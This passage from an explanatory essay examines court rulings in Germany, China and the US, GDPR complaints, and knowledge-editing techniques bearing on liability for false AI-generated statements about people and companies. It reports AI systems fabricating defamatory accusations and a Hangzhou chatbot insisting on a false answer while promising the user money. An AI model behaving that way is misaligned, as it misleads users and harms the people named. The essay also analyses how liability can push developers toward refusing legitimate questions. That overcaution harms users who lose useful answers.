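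The order comes close to the strongest guarantee in the earlier ranking, no false output ever, but only for a handful of claims about two companies. Suppose that people search for the shop 10,000 times a year, that the model would repeat a banned claim in 2% of its overviews, and that a filter catches 99.9% of the repetitions. The filter would miss an average of 0.2 of the 200 bad overviews each year, so the chance of at least one violation in a year would be about 18%. Google could nearly eliminate the risk by not showing overviews for searches that name the shop.

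A violation would not automatically lead to a fine. German courts can order an interferer to stop without finding fault, but they require intent or negligence before they punish a breach of the order. Damages normally require fault as well, and the publishers did not seek any in these proceedings. These rules are fairly lenient on a company that makes an honest mistake, corrects it and then takes the order seriously.

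The ruling is provisional because the publishers used an urgent procedure. Google had one month to appeal. It told a reporter that it planned to do so and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a note by the German law firm TCI Law, states that it is not known whether Google filed the appeal.

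### Other German decisions

The Frankfurt Regional Court had ruled for Google in a case about an overview eight months earlier, on 10 September 2025. A group of doctors complained about an answer on penis enlargement surgery. It stated that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outside the body, when in fact surgeons cut ligaments. The doctors argued that the error would frighten patients away, and they relied on competition law because the overview did not name them.

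The Frankfurt court read the overview as a whole and found it "ultimately not false" because the bullet points below the sentence explained the operation correctly, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The Munich court went through the overviews claim by claim, and nothing in them corrected the false claims. The two results are compatible, but the Frankfurt approach favors developers more, because a long answer has more room for corrections as well as errors.

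Accounts of the Frankfurt court's decision differ. PPC Land reports that the court rejected Google's argument that AI overviews are merely other people's information. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court left open whether they are Google's own statements. Both say the court thought a false overview could in principle break competition law.

A Berlin court came closer to contradicting Munich. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, a perfume company sued under trademark and competition law over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents, and lost. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the court thought users understand such text as a summary of other websites. That reasoning is more convincing for an accurate summary of pages about imitation perfumes than for a connection that appeared on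 no website.

The Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich court on 24 September 2026, in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine that writes longer answers. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, Pfitzer (2026) reports that a search for a doctor's name and the word for "suspension" produced an answer attributing to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor told Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. It did nothing after a lawyer's letter either.

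The Aachen judges thought checking would have been easy. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. This test is risky because a model that accepts any confident objection would also clear the professor who really was convicted. Google would do better to have the model look for evidence that the two men are different people, such as different dates of birth or workplaces.

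In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. He cites courts in Munich and Frankfurt, a Hamburg decision about a chatbot, and an unfair competition ruling by the higher court in Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may address the issue first. His list leaves out Berlin, so "convergence" is a little too strong.

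### Fault in Hangzhou and Georgia

Courts outside Germany have been more willing to excuse a developer that took reasonable care. In a case that Chinese media reported in early 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a chatbot's false answer about a university campus. When the user objected to the answer, the chatbot insisted that it was correct and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

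The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because a program can't make a contract and the company had not authorised it to make offers. It also classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product. Under Chinese law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but the user of a service has to prove that the provider was at fault.

The user couldn't prove it, because the company had displayed warnings about the system's limits and used common techniques to make answers more reliable, including retrieval. He also failed to show that the false answer had caused him any loss. But the court suggested a stricter duty for content that the law prohibits. Its approach fits the duty of effort in the July 2023 Interim Measures.

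A trial court in the US state of Georgia reached a similar result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, as a defendant accused of embezzling the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and didn't publish it.

The court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, two of which relied partly on warnings. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he had the real complaint. Second, Walters failed to show fault. He argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations, but the court replied that this would amount to liability without negligence.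 Third, Walters had suffered no harm, because the only person who read the claim had not believed it.

| Ruling | Was fault necessary? | Effect of warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | No, for an order to stop | Users' general awareness of AI errors was no defence | Google must not repeat most of the claims |
| Hangzhou, reported in 2026 | Yes | They helped to show reasonable care | The user lost |
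| Georgia, 2025 | Yes | They helped to show that the reader would not take the answer as fact, and that OpenAI had taken care | Walters lost |

The cases differ in their facts as well as their legal rules. Walters wanted damages and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, while the Munich publishers wanted Google to stop and had complained twice. US constitutional law also requires some fault before a court can award damages for defamation on a matter of public concern. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is hard to prove when no employee saw the statement before it appeared.

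Later American claimants alleged stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would show that people read the false statements and that it suffered losses, both of which were missing from Walters' case. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely connected him with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said he had warned the company months earlier and the falsehoods continued. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether ignoring the warning was enough to show fault. Starbuck brought a similar case against Google that October.

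### Accuracy in European data-protection law

People in the EU have another possible claim that doesn't depend on their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which resembles a duty of result. It also requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use it for, which resembles a duty of effort. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

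The regulation protects only living people. LG München I confirmed that the Munich publishers couldn't use it because they are companies. But it covers harmless errors about individuals, such as a wrong birthday, for which a defamation claim would be hopeless.

The first complaint about ChatGPT by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, concerned a wrong birthday. According to the complaint, filed in April 2024, ChatGPT repeatedly gave false birth dates for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or delete them. Noyb says OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to certain prompts only by filtering out everything about him.

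The group's second complaint, in March 2025, was about a much worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more believable. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false information could remain inside the model.

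European regulators don't fully agree on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores only statistical relationships between tokens, so people can demand corrections to its answers but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, decided later that year that the question has to be assessed model by model. Its task force on ChatGPT had already concluded that warnings about errors are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. On the effect of such warnings, the regulators are closer to the Munich court than to the Georgia court.

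### Correcting one fact inside a model

Whether a developer can correct a false association depends on where it comes from. The birthday was probably a guess, as in the earlier example of a person missing from the training data. If a model gives several different dates, the developer has no single false date to delete. The developer could train the model to give the correct date, but that would mean adding personal data to comply with a privacy law. Training the model to decline to give a date would avoid this.

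If a model has learned a definite false fact, researchers can sometimes edit it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated part of the network as a table of keys and values. When the model processes a name, one layer produces a list of numbers *k*, the key. The next multiplies it by a matrix *W* to produce another list, the value, which affects what the model writes about that name. To replace the old value *Wk* with a new one, *v*, the simplest edit is

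*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* now gives exactly *v*. In this way the researchers could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including in sentences they had not used for the edit.

However, the edit also affects other names. For a second name with key *j*, the change in value is multiplied by (*k*ᵀ*j*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). If the two keys are equally long and have an overlap of 0.3, the second name's value changes by 30% of the correction. The published method adjusts the formula to reduce such side effects on typical text. These effects may be hardest to avoid for people with similar names and careers, such as the two professors in Aachen, who are also the most likely to be confused with each other.

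An edit can also leave related answers unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that existing methods often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one. If a developer removed Holmen's supposed conviction, the model might still describe him as a prisoner. Replacing Paris with Rome is also simpler than correcting the claim about Holmen, because no crime took place and there is no other fact to substitute. The developer would have to repeat the work for each new model, because training from scratch starts with fresh parameters.

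None of this would have helped the Munich publishers much, because the false connection seems to have arisen when the model combined retrieved pages and may never have existed in its parameters. Google's later overviews distinguished the shop from the dubious company, so a system can correct a specific confusion in its answers. But the correction may not be permanent, which is why the court still saw a risk of repetition.

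Blocking is cruder but more dependable. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. A filter on a name stops every false statement that uses it, but also true ones, such as that Hood was the whistleblower, and statements about anyone else called Brian Hood. A filter that blocks the name only when it appears with an accusation would stop less legitimate text but would miss some paraphrases.

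For now, a law could realistically require developers to keep a specific false statement out of a model's outputs, at least if the model may refuse to answer, but not to remove the statement from the model's parameters and prove that they had done so.

### Whether liability is more feasible than a mandate

The main advantage of liability is that nobody has to define truth for every possible answer or measure an error rate. The judge needs evidence about a single claim, and the burden of proof settles the case when the evidence is inconclusive. A company can also comply without solving hallucination in general, since it only has to deal with the statements people report to it. Liability can also cover errors that the Federal Trade Commission's proposal would excuse. The Munich publishers, for example, did not have to show that Google had steered its system away from the truth.

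The drawback is that the remedy comes after the harm. The Munich publishers waited more than four months from the first search to the judgment, and the Aachen doctor waited nearly four weeks from his first complaint. Even a quick correction can come too late. UTS (2026) describes a Sydney newspaper illustrator who drew a picture for a story about the killing of a three-year-old girl. Google's AI summary named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google corrected the summary quickly, but the correction couldn't reach everyone who had already read the false statement.

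Victims also have to find out that a false statement about them exists. The Aachen doctor learned about his supposed conviction only because a colleague told him. Answers vary, so people may ask about themselves and see nothing wrong. If a false claim appears in 5% of answers, someone who checks ten times has about a 60% chance of missing it. Pfitzer advises victims to keep screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because they may not be able to reproduce the answer later.

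Most false answers have no suitable claimant. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a new law or the wrong deadline for voting, it damages nobody's reputation. The user may have lost money or the chance to vote, but would have to prove the loss and, in Hangzhou or Georgia, the developer's fault. Few people would sue over a small loss. Defamation and data-protection claims therefore give developers a reason to be careful about named people and companies, but much less reason to be careful about medicine, tax or history.

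They may also push developers to limit too strictly what their systems write about those people and companies. TCI Law points out that the safest response to the Munich ruling would be to build an AI system that never writes anything negative about anyone. Such a system would be useless to someone who asks whether an email is a phishing attempt.

The incentive to refuse is strong because a developer earns only a small part of what an answer is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 0.1 cents from each answer about a shop's honesty, and that the answer is worth 50 cents to the reader. One answer in 10,000 contains a damaging falsehood, which costs the company an average of €100 in legal expenses. That is 1 cent per answer, more than the company earns, so it does better by refusing all such questions. Even if each falsehood cost the shop €1,000, or 10 cents per answer,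 readers would lose more from refusals than shops would gain.

Google already withholds many AI overviews. According to heise online, it has reduced them to less than 1% of searches on some sensitive subjects, such as medicine and finance. Search engine users lose fairly little when an overview is withheld, because they still get the ordinary links, whereas a chatbot that refuses to answer may leave its users with nothing.

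A rule that applied only after a complaint would weaken the incentive to refuse. In the same example, if one falsehood in 50 led to a complaint, and investigating and correcting it cost €20, the expense would fall to 0.004 cents per answer and answering would be profitable again. The company would have to investigate every plausible complaint, including those where the falsehood isn't obvious, or victims would again fall into the gap that worried the Munich court. It would also need to check whether the complaints were true, since a dishonest shop has just as much reason to object to a true warning.
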